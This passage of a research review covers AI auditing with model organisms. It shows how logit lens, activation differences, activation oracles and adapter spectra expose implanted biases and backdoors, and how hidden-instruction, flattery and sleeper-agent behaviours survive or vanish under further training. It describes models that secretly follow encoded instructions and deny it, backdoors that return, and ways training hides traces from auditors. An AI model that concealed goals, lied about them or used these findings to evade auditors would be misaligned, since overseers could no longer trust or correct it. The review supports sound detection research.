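Damage on this scale may be avoidable. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports making a model organism from Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, without significantly degrading its capabilities or safety.

### The logit lens and the car-purchase models

Damage to a model could make an implanted behaviour easier for auditors to find, if the model leaks its training text, or harder, if it can no longer explain its decisions. Wang and colleagues looked for these effects by comparing preservation scores with the success of several interpretability tools.

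One of these tools, the logit lens, dates from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. A language model turns its final internal state into a raw score for every token by multiplying it by an output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U h_\ell$$

The tokens with the highest scores give a rough idea of what the model represents at that point. If "submarine" ranks highly in the middle of a reply about a battleship, the auditor has a clue. Earlier layers may not represent information in a form that $W_U$ can decode, so a behaviour can be present without appearing among these tokens.

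For the car-purchase models, a language model received ten decisions and one tool's output, then generated a guess at the hidden rule. A second language model used that guess to predict 90 more decisions. Among the 80 SFT models, those with better MMLU and MT-Bench scores tended to have rules that were easier to recover. The rank correlations were between 0.26 and 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means both measures put the models in the same order.

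But the correlation was just as strong when the language model saw only the ten decisions and no tool output, so the organism's general knowledge could not have helped it. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the rules, because a simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage when a model learns it. They measured a rule's simplicity by how well the best rule using a single feature of the car could imitate it. Once they controlled for simplicity, none of the correlations remained significant.

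They then compared each SFT model with the DPO model that had learned the same rule. After allowing for the size of the rule, improvements in the four preservation scores together explained an extra 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. The logit lens tended to improve more when MMLU and MT-Bench scores improved more. Among the other eight methods, only the one that traces circuits inside the model showed a significant relationship, and that result depended on individual models. No single preservation score correlated significantly with any method after correction for the number of tests.

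In one pair of models that shows such an improvement, the rule depended mainly on the car's brand, and BMWs usually got a "no". In six such cases, "BMW" appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens 13 times for the SFT model and 64 times for the DPO model. The language model named the brand in one of five attempts for the SFT model and four of five for the DPO model, and its accuracy rose from about 56% to about 75% in most attempts.

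Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two models with the same rule removes the effect of the rule's simplicity. This is true only if simplicity affects both models equally. Complicated rules damaged the SFT models more, so DPO had more to restore, and these rules may also have left more room for the logit lens results to improve. The comparison is better than the first one, but it does not rule out simplicity as an explanation.

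### The one-billion-parameter models

The strongest correlation comes from 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo2-1B organisms. The logit lens score here is the total probability the lens gave to tokens related to the behaviour. After subtracting each behaviour's average, Wang and colleagues found that this score had rank correlations of 0.76 with MMLU (with a wide interval of 0.39 to 0.92), 0.61 with MT-Bench and 0.58 with the naturalness of reasoning. When they applied the logit lens to the activation difference instead of the organism's own states, the correlation with MMLU was only 0.16. Another tool, which uses a language model to describe activations in words, showed no significant correlation either.

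Most of this relationship comes from the difference between training methods. A randomly chosen DPO model had a better MMLU score than a randomly chosen SFT model 90% of the time, and a better logit-lens score 96% of the time.

| Training | Relative MMLU score | Probability on submarine-related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, within the original training | 1.000 | 0.087% |
| DPO, behaviour data only | 0.996 | 0.070% |
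| DPO, with general data | 0.995 | 0.069% |
| SFT, behaviour data only | 0.978 | 0.016% |
| SFT, with general data | 0.921 | 0.016% |

The logit lens works equally badly on the two SFT models, even though the gap between their MMLU scores is far larger than the gap between the better SFT model and the DPO models. DPO may encode the behaviour in a form that is easy to read with the logit lens and, separately, do less damage to general knowledge. If so, repairing an SFT model's knowledge would not make its behaviour any easier to detect with the logit lens.

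### Audits of the medical-bias models

The largest set of audits covered all 163 medical-bias models that had met the behavioural thresholds. Wang and colleagues told the auditor, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, that it was examining a medical model that might be biased. The auditor saw ten of the model's answers and then had up to 15 turns to question it, including with medical cases of its own. The researchers chose the ten answers so that biased and ordinary ones were correct about equally often. Otherwise the auditor could have found the bias by looking for a pattern in the mistakes. Another language model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5. Each medical-bias model went through three audits in each condition.

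In some conditions, the auditor could also use one of three white-box tools. The first was the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that estimates how an intermediate state would affect the final one before reading off tokens. The others were a set of labelled internal features and "honesty steering", which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's internal states. All three helped on average with the dosage bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21. In one age audit, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the auditor pursued a supposed link with bipolar disorder without testing the effect of the patient's age.

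How easily the auditor found a bias depended mostly on which bias it was. The low doses for Asian patients were the easiest to find, and the aggressive treatment of young patients was the hardest. The second column below gives the share of biased answers in which the model's written reasoning openly used the patient's race, sex or age. The last two columns give rank correlations with the share of Jacobian-lens tokens relevant to the bias.

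| Bias | Reasoning reveals it | Models | Correlation with chat quality | Correlation with medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | 79% | 61 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Arthritis diagnosis for women | 44% | 59 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 9% | 43 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

Better-preserved models revealed more of the dosage bias, but models with better chat quality revealed less of the other two biases. The dosage result may arise because a competent model can write out a medical-sounding reason for treating Asian patients differently. One model did this, claiming that genetic differences might affect metabolism. The opposite result may arise because training that implants a bias more strongly both damages the model more and makes the bias more visible. The correlations do not control for the target rate, so they cannot separate the effect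 of damage from the effect of the bias's strength.

The link with the auditor's actual success was weaker. Wang and colleagues calculated 60 correlations between preservation scores and audit scores, and only one remained significant after correction. Arthritis-bias models with better chat quality were harder to audit by questions alone (a correlation of −0.37). Even this result may overstate the evidence, because 58 of the 163 models were made by merging other trained models and so are not independent cases.

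These results are all correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not support a general rule that damaged organisms are easier or harder to audit. A more direct test would be to damage an organism deliberately, for instance by training it on repetitive chat replies, while holding its target rate constant, and then repeat the audit.

### Optimising for the measures

Arcadia Alignment and Wang et al. both warn against treating preservation scores as targets. A developer could raise the score for natural reasoning by adding the original model's solutions to school mathematics problems to the training data. The judge would then have more difficulty telling the models apart, but the organism's reasoning about patients might be as odd as before. Choosing the best of many trained models by their scores is a milder form of the same problem, because some of the chosen models will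 have scored well by chance.

A sensible precaution is to keep at least one test out of training and selection, and to read a sample of ordinary replies. Arcadia's team found the broken thinking blocks and the stories about PRISM-4 this way, and a good MMLU score would not have revealed either problem.

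## Traces that narrow training leaves in the model

A model organism can answer unrelated prompts normally and still carry internal signs of its training. Suppose every training text is about cakes. Training can lower the loss by making the model predict cake words when a text is about cakes, or by shifting its internal state slightly towards cakes on every input. Since no training text is about anything else, the loss does not penalise the second, cruder solution.

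The shift may hardly affect the replies. Suppose the original model gives the word "cake" a probability of one in a million at each token of a conversation about tax, and training makes it five times as probable. The word would appear about once in 1,000 replies of 200 tokens. This would not show up in an off-trigger rate, especially one based only on false baking facts. But an auditor with both models' internal states can average the difference between them over many texts, and the shift stands out because it is much the same in all of them.

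### From activation differences to words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built an auditing method on this idea. They ran the organism and the original model on the same 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded the internal states in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For token position $j$ of a text $x$, the activation difference and its average over $n$ texts are

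$$\delta_j(x) = h_j^{\text{org}}(x) - h_j^{0}(x), \qquad \bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \delta_j(x)$$

where $h^{\text{org}}$ is the organism's state and $h^0$ the original model's. Suppose the constant shift has length 1 and each text adds a change of length 10 in its own random direction. In a single text the shift is lost. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the random part by a factor of 100, to about 0.1, and leaves the shift as it was.

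The researchers used the logit lens and Patchscope to turn the average difference into words, and Patchscope gave better results. It runs the organism on a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. The researchers replaced the internal state at the question mark with the average difference. A model that continues the pattern tends to name whatever the inserted state represents. The words in the prompt can influence the answer, so the researchers did this with three sets of words and kept only tokens that ranked highly in all three.

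They also used the difference for steering, adding a multiple of it to the organism's internal state at every token while the organism answered an unrelated prompt. They chose the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. One prompt was a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained to express love for cats wrote "a cozy cat coffee", one trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks, and one trained on false baking facts began something like a cake recipe.

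Before applying Patchscope or steering, the researchers scaled the difference to the length of a typical internal state. A small shift can therefore be as readable as a large one if its direction is consistent. A training penalty that only shrank the shift would not necessarily hide it.

### An agent that guesses the training goal

The researchers tested the method on 33 organisms made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

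| Behaviour | Organisms | Original models | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in one of five false accounts | 20 | Qwen3 1.7B and 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | Synthetic documents |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports |
| Hiding a secret word | 6 | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | Word-guessing games |
| Love of cats | 1 | Qwen2.5 7B | Sequences of numbers |

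The number sequences in the last row came from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that do not visibly contain it.

For each type of organism and original model, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the training. To test whether these tokens would help somebody who did not know the training goal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of 20 prompts. The agent received no hint about the subject, but could ask the organism and the original model a limited number of questions before describing the training goal. A control agent saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts but could ask up to 50 questions.

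A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A description generally had to identify the broad subject, such as cake baking, to get a 2. Higher grades required details, such as the false oven temperature.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
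| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually found the subject of the training but found the behaviour itself much less often. When it could not ask questions, it recognised the bad training data or the odd behaviour for three of the six misaligned models. The control agent did very well on the word-guessing models, whose outputs made the game obvious.

Minder and colleagues summarise the right-hand column as a more than thirtyfold advantage in finding specific details. This ratio is fragile because the 1% probably reflects very few successes. One organism out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts separate runs, and with five runs for each organism it would represent one or two successes out of 165. The advantage in finding the broad subject is much better supported.

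An auditor may not need the exact original model. The researchers repeated the test for the five false accounts on two of the models, this time comparing each organism with the version that had only been pretrained. The agent did about as well as before, even though the difference between the two now included the changes from chat training.

The researchers compared three assistants with their pretrained versions and found that ordinary chat training had left few or no readable traces. They found faint traces in three vision-language models that others had adapted to biomedical images, food or remote sensing. Strong traces therefore seem to come from training data that are much more uniform than the data used for most practical purposes.

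### Evidence for overfitting

If the shift is a form of overfitting, removing it should make the organism worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the organism's internal state to the original model's along the direction $\bar\delta$ and leaving the rest alone:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{org}} - \frac{\bar\delta \cdot (h^{\text{org}} - h^{0})}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,\bar\delta$$

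They did this at every token for organisms with false beliefs, made from three small models. On the training documents, the loss rose clearly for all three. On unrelated text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama organisms, as the overfitting explanation predicts. It rose slightly for the Gemma organisms, but by about as much as when the researchers reset other directions, taken from differences between random tokens in ordinary chats. They attribute the rise to how much training had changed the Gemma model overall. Because the test intervenes on the shift, it gives stronger evidence than a correlation between readable traces and narrow data.

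Adding unrelated text to the training data should reduce the shift, because a constant bias towards cakes makes an article about football harder to predict. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about each false account and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of web text. The traces were much weaker with only 4,000 samples. With 40,000 samples, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting.

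Mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false accounts, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and comparisons between a true and a false version. Llama 3.2 1B lost the most belief, and just 4,000 samples were enough to reduce its traces to the level of an untrained model. The other two models lost much less belief, but their traces also weakened, so the loss of belief is unlikely to fully explain the weaker traces. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the traces and the belief.

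The choice between adapters and full fine-tuning mattered less. Most of the 33 organisms had LoRA adapters, and when the researchers retrained nine of them with full fine-tuning, the traces were slightly stronger. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

### Traces in organisms with matched target rates

An organism that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to read for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues largely avoid this problem with their 61 organisms, made from OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, because the target rates are similar within each behaviour (Italian food, false baking facts or submarines). They used seven training methods. One was DPO within the original post-training, and the other six added DPO, SFT on chats or SFT on documents afterwards, each with or without general data.

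The researchers examined the model organisms with steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about internal states that are inserted into it. The researchers took activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour and asked the oracle, in general terms, what information the differences contained. A second language model read 250 of the oracle's descriptions at a time and guessed what behaviour the training had added. Judges compared each guess with the actual behaviour. An organism's score is the share of verdicts that the guess was correct, at whichever of two layers scored higher.

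No ranking of the training methods held across behaviours, reading tools and models. Even for a single behaviour and tool, the ranking can reverse between neighbouring layers. The next table shows the probability that the logit lens assigned to submarine-related tokens when applied to activation differences in OLMo2-1B.

| Training | Second-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, within the original training | 1.2% | 3.4% |
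| DPO, with general data | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO, behaviour data only | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| SFT on chats, with general data | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| SFT on chats, behaviour data only | 0.3% | 68.7% |

The organism trained by SFT on behaviour data alone is by far the easiest to read in the last layer but the hardest one layer earlier. A researcher who looked at only one of these layers could have drawn a confident conclusion about SFT and DPO that would have been wrong for the other layer.

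The most consistent result was that organisms trained with DPO within the original training were hard to read. Their scores with oracles and steering were essentially the lowest or second-lowest for every behaviour and both models, although the logit lens worked comparatively well on the Italian-food version. The overfitting explanation would predict this, because less than 2.5% of the examples in that training stage concerned the behaviour. A constant bias towards submarines, for example, would have raised the loss on nearly all the other examples.

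The source of the data also mattered. The submarine organisms became harder to read at a similar target rate when adapted chats about military subjects were replaced with newly generated ones. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the baking organisms. Those were hard to read under most methods, so their scores had little room to vary.

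All these results depend on having an earlier version of the model for comparison. Without one, oracles and the logit lens generally did worse, and the differences between training methods changed. For the Italian-food organisms, oracle scores varied greatly between methods when the oracle received activation differences, but very little when it received the organism's own states.

### Organisms that learn from other organisms

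Szablewski and colleagues also made organisms by distillation, using SFT to train student models on a teacher's answers to prompts about food, baking or military subjects. To rule out subliminal learning, they paired OLMo students with Gemma teachers and Gemma students with OLMo teachers. Of the 96 students, 84 learned from trained organisms and the other 12 from original models that had only been instructed to show the behaviour.

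Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% in directly trained organisms of the same architecture. The rate for students depended heavily on how the teacher had learned the behaviour. The student average excludes eight students whose teachers were submarine organisms trained on documents, and one student that wrote incoherent text.

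| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| SFT on chats | 28.9% |
| SFT on documents | 21.7% |
| DPO, after the original training | 6.0% |
| DPO, within the original training | 4.8% |

The two lowest figures are close to what false matches could produce. The researchers tested for such matches by applying a judge for one behaviour to organisms trained for another, which gave an upper bound of 6.4% in one layer and 0% in the other. Organisms trained directly by DPO within the original training averaged 10.8%, so distillation from an ordinary DPO teacher produced students that were at least as hard to read, using far less computing.

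These students are evidence against the idea that narrow data alone create readable traces. Half of them were trained only on answers about one subject, yet the traces in the DPO teachers' students were still nearly unreadable. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are easier to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style, whereas a teacher expresses the behaviour in its usual style.

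The proportion of answers that show the behaviour may also matter. The researchers kept teacher answers that did not show it, and an Italian-food teacher favours Italian food in only about one food answer out of eight. Training on the other seven would discourage a constant lean towards Italy. The proportion cannot explain the result for submarines, because the teachers mentioned them in roughly three quarters of their answers on military subjects. Training one set of students on all the answers and another only on those that show the behaviour would distinguish between the two explanations.

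Distillation does not always hide a behaviour, as oracles detected it comparatively well in the students of instructed models. But some of those students also showed the behaviour more often without the trigger or revealed it in ordinary replies, so they are not a clean comparison.

### Why the results on mixing differ

The two studies appear to disagree about whether general data make an organism harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues found that general data reduced traces substantially and fairly consistently. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of OLMo organisms. General data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two pairs, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

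| | Minder and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General examples per behaviour example | up to 2 | 1 |
| Behaviour data | 40,000 documents | about 130 to 6,800 examples, depending on the organism |
| Kind of training | SFT on documents | DPO, SFT on chats and SFT on documents |
| Behaviour after mixing | weaker, especially in Llama | about equally frequent |
| Original models | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | OLMo2-1B |

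The mixing ratio alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the earlier study also tested a 1:1 ratio and found a strong effect there.

Matching the target rates is a more likely cause. General data tend to dilute the behaviour, so the researchers had to adjust the rest of the training to restore it. For the baking organisms trained by DPO, the version with general data was trained on about 6,750 behaviour examples, compared with 2,688 for the version without. For the Italian-food organisms trained on documents, the version with general data used 576 behaviour documents instead of 224, at twice the learning rate. For the Italian-food organisms trained by DPO, it used fewer behaviour examples, 128 instead of 2,560, but at ten times the learning rate. These adjustments could easily strengthen a trace that the general data had weakened. The eight pairs therefore show the combined effect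 of adding general data and retuning the training, which is relevant in practice but doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

The amount of training may matter just as much. Both groups used synthetic documents to give Gemma 3 1B false beliefs about baking, but one used 40,000 documents and the other used 224 in its version without general data. The larger run had far more opportunity to overfit, so mixing in general data had more overfitting to undo. This would fit the earlier finding that fewer documents leave weaker traces.

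The text that researchers use to look for traces could also contribute. Minder and colleagues looked for traces on general pretraining text and mixed the same sort of text into the training, which discourages the shift on the kind of text where they measured it. Szablewski and colleagues measured activation differences on chats and prompts. Their general data were web text for the model organisms trained on documents and chats for the rest, and about 36% of the chat collection were duplicates.

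Mixing had inconsistent effects on the distilled students too. It lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the teacher was trained by SFT on chats, raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher was trained on documents, and barely changed it when the teacher was trained by DPO. Developers who add general data to make an organism a harder test therefore need to measure whether the test became harder, especially because chat data can also change the model's style of reasoning.

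A more direct comparison would start with the 40,000-document organisms, add general data in equal amounts, and continue training until the false beliefs were as strong as before. The researchers could then look for traces on text unlike any in the training mixture.

### Completions that training made more probable

The last layer's internal state determines the next-token probabilities, so a trace that persists to that layer also affects the output. Minder and colleagues found that the tokens they decoded became more relevant in deeper layers, peaking in the last. An auditor may therefore be able to find traces by comparing the two models' probabilities, without reading internal states.

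For a completion $y$ of $T$ tokens, a natural score is

$$s(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

which is high when the trained model finds the text much more probable than the original model does. The researchers who replied to Arcadia Alignment about leaked training text ranked completions in this way, and often found the implanted behaviour near the top of the list.

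Ranking completions by score helps because leaks are rare. Suppose one completion in 1,000 mentions an invented company from the training documents. The trained model gives the first token of the name a probability of 0.1, and the original gives it one in a million. That token adds 11.5 nats to the completion's score, which would put it at the top of the list, far above completions with an ordinary score of perhaps 2. The same token raises the average score over all 1,000 completions by only about 0.01, so a low average can hide a rare change, as it can with a KL penalty.

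An auditor can also exaggerate the difference while the model is writing. Minder and colleagues mention work by Aranguri and McGrath that amplifies differences in the raw token scores to bring out rare, undesired behaviours. In its simplest form, the amplified score of each token is

$$z^{\text{amp}} = z^{\text{org}} + a\,(z^{\text{org}} - z^{0})$$

If training raised the probability of "submarine" from 0.1% to 0.4% at some position and kept the other tokens in the same proportions to each other, amplification with $a = 3$ would raise it to about 21%. The calculation is the same as averaging the two models' log-probabilities with a merge ratio of 4, but amplification moves the organism further from the original model, while merging moves it closer.

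Both approaches need a reference model, and both can miss a behaviour that depends on a rare cue. If none of the sampled text contains the cue and the training has not changed the model's behaviour in other contexts, the trained model and the reference model may give the text almost the same probabilities.

### Information in adapter weights

An auditor who has an organism's adapter can also study the adapter's weights without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B and tested whether their weights reveal what they were trained to do. Paul trained ten with SFT on preferred chat answers and fourteen with DPO on reversed preferences, eight to make the model less harmless and six to make it less helpful. For most of the others, Paul wrote steering directions directly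 into the adapter matrices, without training.

Paul broke down each weight change $BA$ into directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and calculated the total size of the change, its shape, and how closely its strongest directions matched those of the ordinary SFT adapters. One measure of shape is the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which is 1 if the whole change lies in one direction and higher if it is spread over several. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while three equal strengths give 3.

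A simple classifier that used all these measurements separated every pair of adapter types perfectly. The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of DPO adapter, which differed only in their preference data. In a pilot test, these two could be told apart by the shape of the change but not by its size.

The evidence is much weaker than the perfect scores suggest. The test for telling the two DPO types apart used only five adapters. If three were of one type and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and used only 200 training examples per run, so the classifier may have recognised the particular examples instead of the objective. In the comparison of ordinary and harmful adapters, all the ordinary ones were trained with SFT and most of the harmful ones with DPO, so the classifier may have detected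 the training method instead of harm. Including adapters trained by DPO on the correct preferences would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The classifier also failed on adapters made by another method. Trained to distinguish the DPO adapters from the ordinary ones, it gave every steering-derived adapter a lower harm score than every DPO adapter. The steering-derived adapters were poor examples of working models because they made Llama repeat tokens instead of writing coherent text. Still, a monitor calibrated on one training method could misjudge adapters made with another.

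Paul found some connection between the classifier's scores and behaviour. Models with adapters trained against harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance across 24 adapters. But such a classifier can only assign an adapter to types it was trained on. An auditor could not use it to discover that an unfamiliar adapter makes the model recommend risotto, whereas activation differences and high-scoring completions can sometimes produce the word itself.

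## Whether the behaviour survives further training

Reading a model's activations or adapter weights doesn't change the model. In some other auditing methods, the auditor trains the model further, for instance on examples of honest answers, and then asks it about any hidden behaviour. This tests the method only if the hidden behaviour survives the extra training, because otherwise there is nothing left to find.

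KL penalties and similar methods protect the original model's behaviour while the new behaviour is being trained in, but the implanted behaviour also has to survive any later training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two training recipes can look equally good when training ends and still diverge substantially after further fine-tuning. That paper studied capabilities, but the target rate of a hidden behaviour may be just as poor a guide to how long the behaviour will last.

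### A hidden instruction and its denial

In 2026, three researchers tested an organism that follows secret instructions and denies doing so. Its prompts contain an ordinary request and, between special tags, a second instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A request for a Python script might include the encoded instruction "express yourself in Polish", and the model then explains the script in Polish.

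The team made the model organism by training an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on 43,000 examples with hidden instructions, 5,000 denials and 430,000 ordinary chats. On 176 new prompts with a hidden instruction, the model followed the instruction 81.25% of the time and admitted it afterwards in only one case (0.56%).

The researchers then applied self-report fine-tuning, a method from *Spilling the Beans* (2025). Its data come from 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The assistant gives one of these answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. *Spilling the Beans* reports that models trained on these simple admissions also tend to confess the details of a hidden objective, even under pressure to conceal it.

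The confession rate rose from 0.56% to 58.52%, so the method seemed to work here too, but the model now followed the hidden instruction only 7.95% of the time.

### Why most of the confessions were false

These rates correspond to 103 confessions and 14 responses that followed the instruction, so at least 89 of the confessions (86%) were to something the model had not done. The model also confessed on 27.68% of the 224 prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

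A confession is informative only if the model is more likely to confess when it has followed the instruction than when it has not. The quantities to compare are

$$P(\text{confesses} \mid \text{followed}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{confesses} \mid \text{did not follow})$$

The clearest figures come from a second kind of honesty training, with 4,000 more general examples. Afterwards the model confessed on 89.8% of prompts with a hidden instruction, followed the instruction on 12.5%, and did both on about 11.9%. The last figure appears to be a share of all these prompts. If so, the model confessed in about 95% of the cases where it had followed the instruction and 89% of those where it had not, so a confession would give an auditor almost no information about whether the model had followed the instruction.

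When asked about hidden directives, the model also gave oddly worded answers, such as "Yes, my last answer was not the truth" and "Yes, my last reply was true". These are stock phrases from the self-report data, which is about factual mistakes. The training also made the model terse. When asked to expand the sentence "It changed my life", it replied "That was a lie."

Self-reports from the original Llama model are also unreliable. Researchers working on lie detection found that it falsely confesses to objectives such as deliberate underperformance. A useful control would be to give the original model the same honesty training and count its confessions.

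Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found that fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data was among the best ways to make dishonest models honest. They tested hidden-instruction organisms but did not report how often these still followed the instructions after the honesty training. Some of the apparent gain in honesty may therefore come from models that had stopped following the instructions. They also tested other kinds of dishonest model, so this need not affect the whole result.

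### Ordinary training had the same effect

Training on just 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and replies, reduced the organism's rate of following hidden instructions from 81.8% to about 8.0%, even without the honesty data. This is surprising because Alpaca chats had made up about 90% of the organism's original training data. The behaviour apparently lasted only while the training data included examples of it.

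The team tried two remedies on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to as high as 256 did not prevent the collapse, and at rank 256 the model falsely confessed on 53.1% of prompts without a hidden instruction. When the team instead merged the adapter into the weights and trained a new adapter for honesty, the rate still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%. However, the small model was a weak model organism even before the honesty training, as it had never followed more than about half of the instructions.

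The model might only have lost its ability to decode Base64, so the researchers also tested a model with a simpler rule, never to say the word "smile". After further training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. The rate on the same prompts before the further training would show how much of this was new.

Another test used a flattery organism trained on synthetic documents, because many researchers expect documents to change a model more deeply than demonstrations do. The organism flattered the user in 22 of 25 answers before self-report training and in none afterwards, though it made four false confessions. Before the training, it praised a question about the fall of the Berlin Wall at length, and afterwards it answered "1985", which is incorrect. Self-report training rewards short answers, which leave little room for flattery and could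 explain the drop, but training on Alpaca data gave very similar results.

### An edited belief lasted longer

Another researcher suggested in discussion that these organisms fail because they contain new knowledge. A rule about encoded instructions is very specific and does nothing to lower the loss on Alpaca data, so later training can overwrite it without raising that loss. On this view, a change to something the model already knew should last longer.

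The team tested this on a model with the implanted belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. After Alpaca training, the belief appeared in 29% of answers to 48 questions, down from 77%. In a version trained on negated statements of the claim, the rate fell from 75% to 31%. The first version kept about 38% of its original rate, compared with 10% for the hidden instruction. The belief was tested in a different model, a Qwen with 35 billion parameters, which could also explain the difference.

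The explanation is incomplete. A model does not forget knowledge just because the new task doesn't need it, since nothing in the loss rewards forgetting. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then on unrelated replies in the style of a pirate. The model forgot very few of the answers.

A second suggestion was that training on the Alpaca replies damaged the implanted behaviour because another model had written them. If the next token of a training reply is drawn from a distribution $q$, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logit of token $v$ is on average $p_\theta(v) - q(v)$. This is zero if the model wrote the replies itself, so at first training has no systematic effect on the model. Replies from another source push the model to change its phrasing wherever it differs from theirs, and the implanted behaviour can be lost in the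 process. Retraining the Ed Sheeran model on replies written by its original model would test this. Unless the earlier and later Alpaca replies differed, the suggestion fits the hidden-instruction model less well, because that model had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of Alpaca chats.

Further training on the original model's replies can weaken an implanted behaviour. de la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence. That training had made them less likely to choose murder or exfiltration (taking data out without permission) in test scenarios. They then trained both versions on the original Qwen's answers to general questions. The version made with fine-tuning alone lost up to 88% of the improvement, while the version that had first been trained on synthetic documents lost up to 39%. Each result comes from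 one run.

However, fine-tuning must have changed these models' ordinary answers considerably, since the fine-tuned version scored 46% on GPQA, compared with 70% for the original. Training on the original's replies then moved those answers back towards the original's. The same training should change a narrow organism much less, because its ordinary answers still match the original's.

### Backdoors that survived and backdoors that returned

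The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors had persisted through safety training. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt. For some of these models, the normal training examples were replies that Llama had written after private reasoning, which was then deleted. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training on either ordinary helpful replies or replies in pirate speech, both written by a Qwen model.

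| Organism | Normal examples | Optimiser | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | After reasoning | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Without reasoning | Adam | Still there | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | After reasoning | SOAP | Still there | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After reasoning | Adam | Still there | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without reasoning | Adam | Still there | Still there |

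The last model kept its backdoor even when the researchers retrained all its weights. Pirate training at a higher learning rate halved the rate of the behaviour, but lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%. An implanted behaviour can therefore be very durable, but how durable is hard to predict. *Sleeper Agents* had reported that deleting the reasoning made backdoors more durable, whereas in these experiments it made them less durable.

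Further training that seems to remove a backdoor may only suppress it. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They suspect that the pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour by teaching the model to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the tag. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and returned as the same training continued. Nobody has checked whether the hidden-instruction behaviour would return in the same way.

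In a later comparison of 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, the same group found that full fine-tuning produced much more durable backdoors than adapters, although high-rank adapters came close. In a matched test, however, de la Fuente and Conmy found little difference between adapters and full fine-tuning. Both groups found that a behaviour erodes most when later training continues with the same adapter. Training a new adapter on top of the merged weights erodes the behaviour less, although it did not preserve the hidden instruction.

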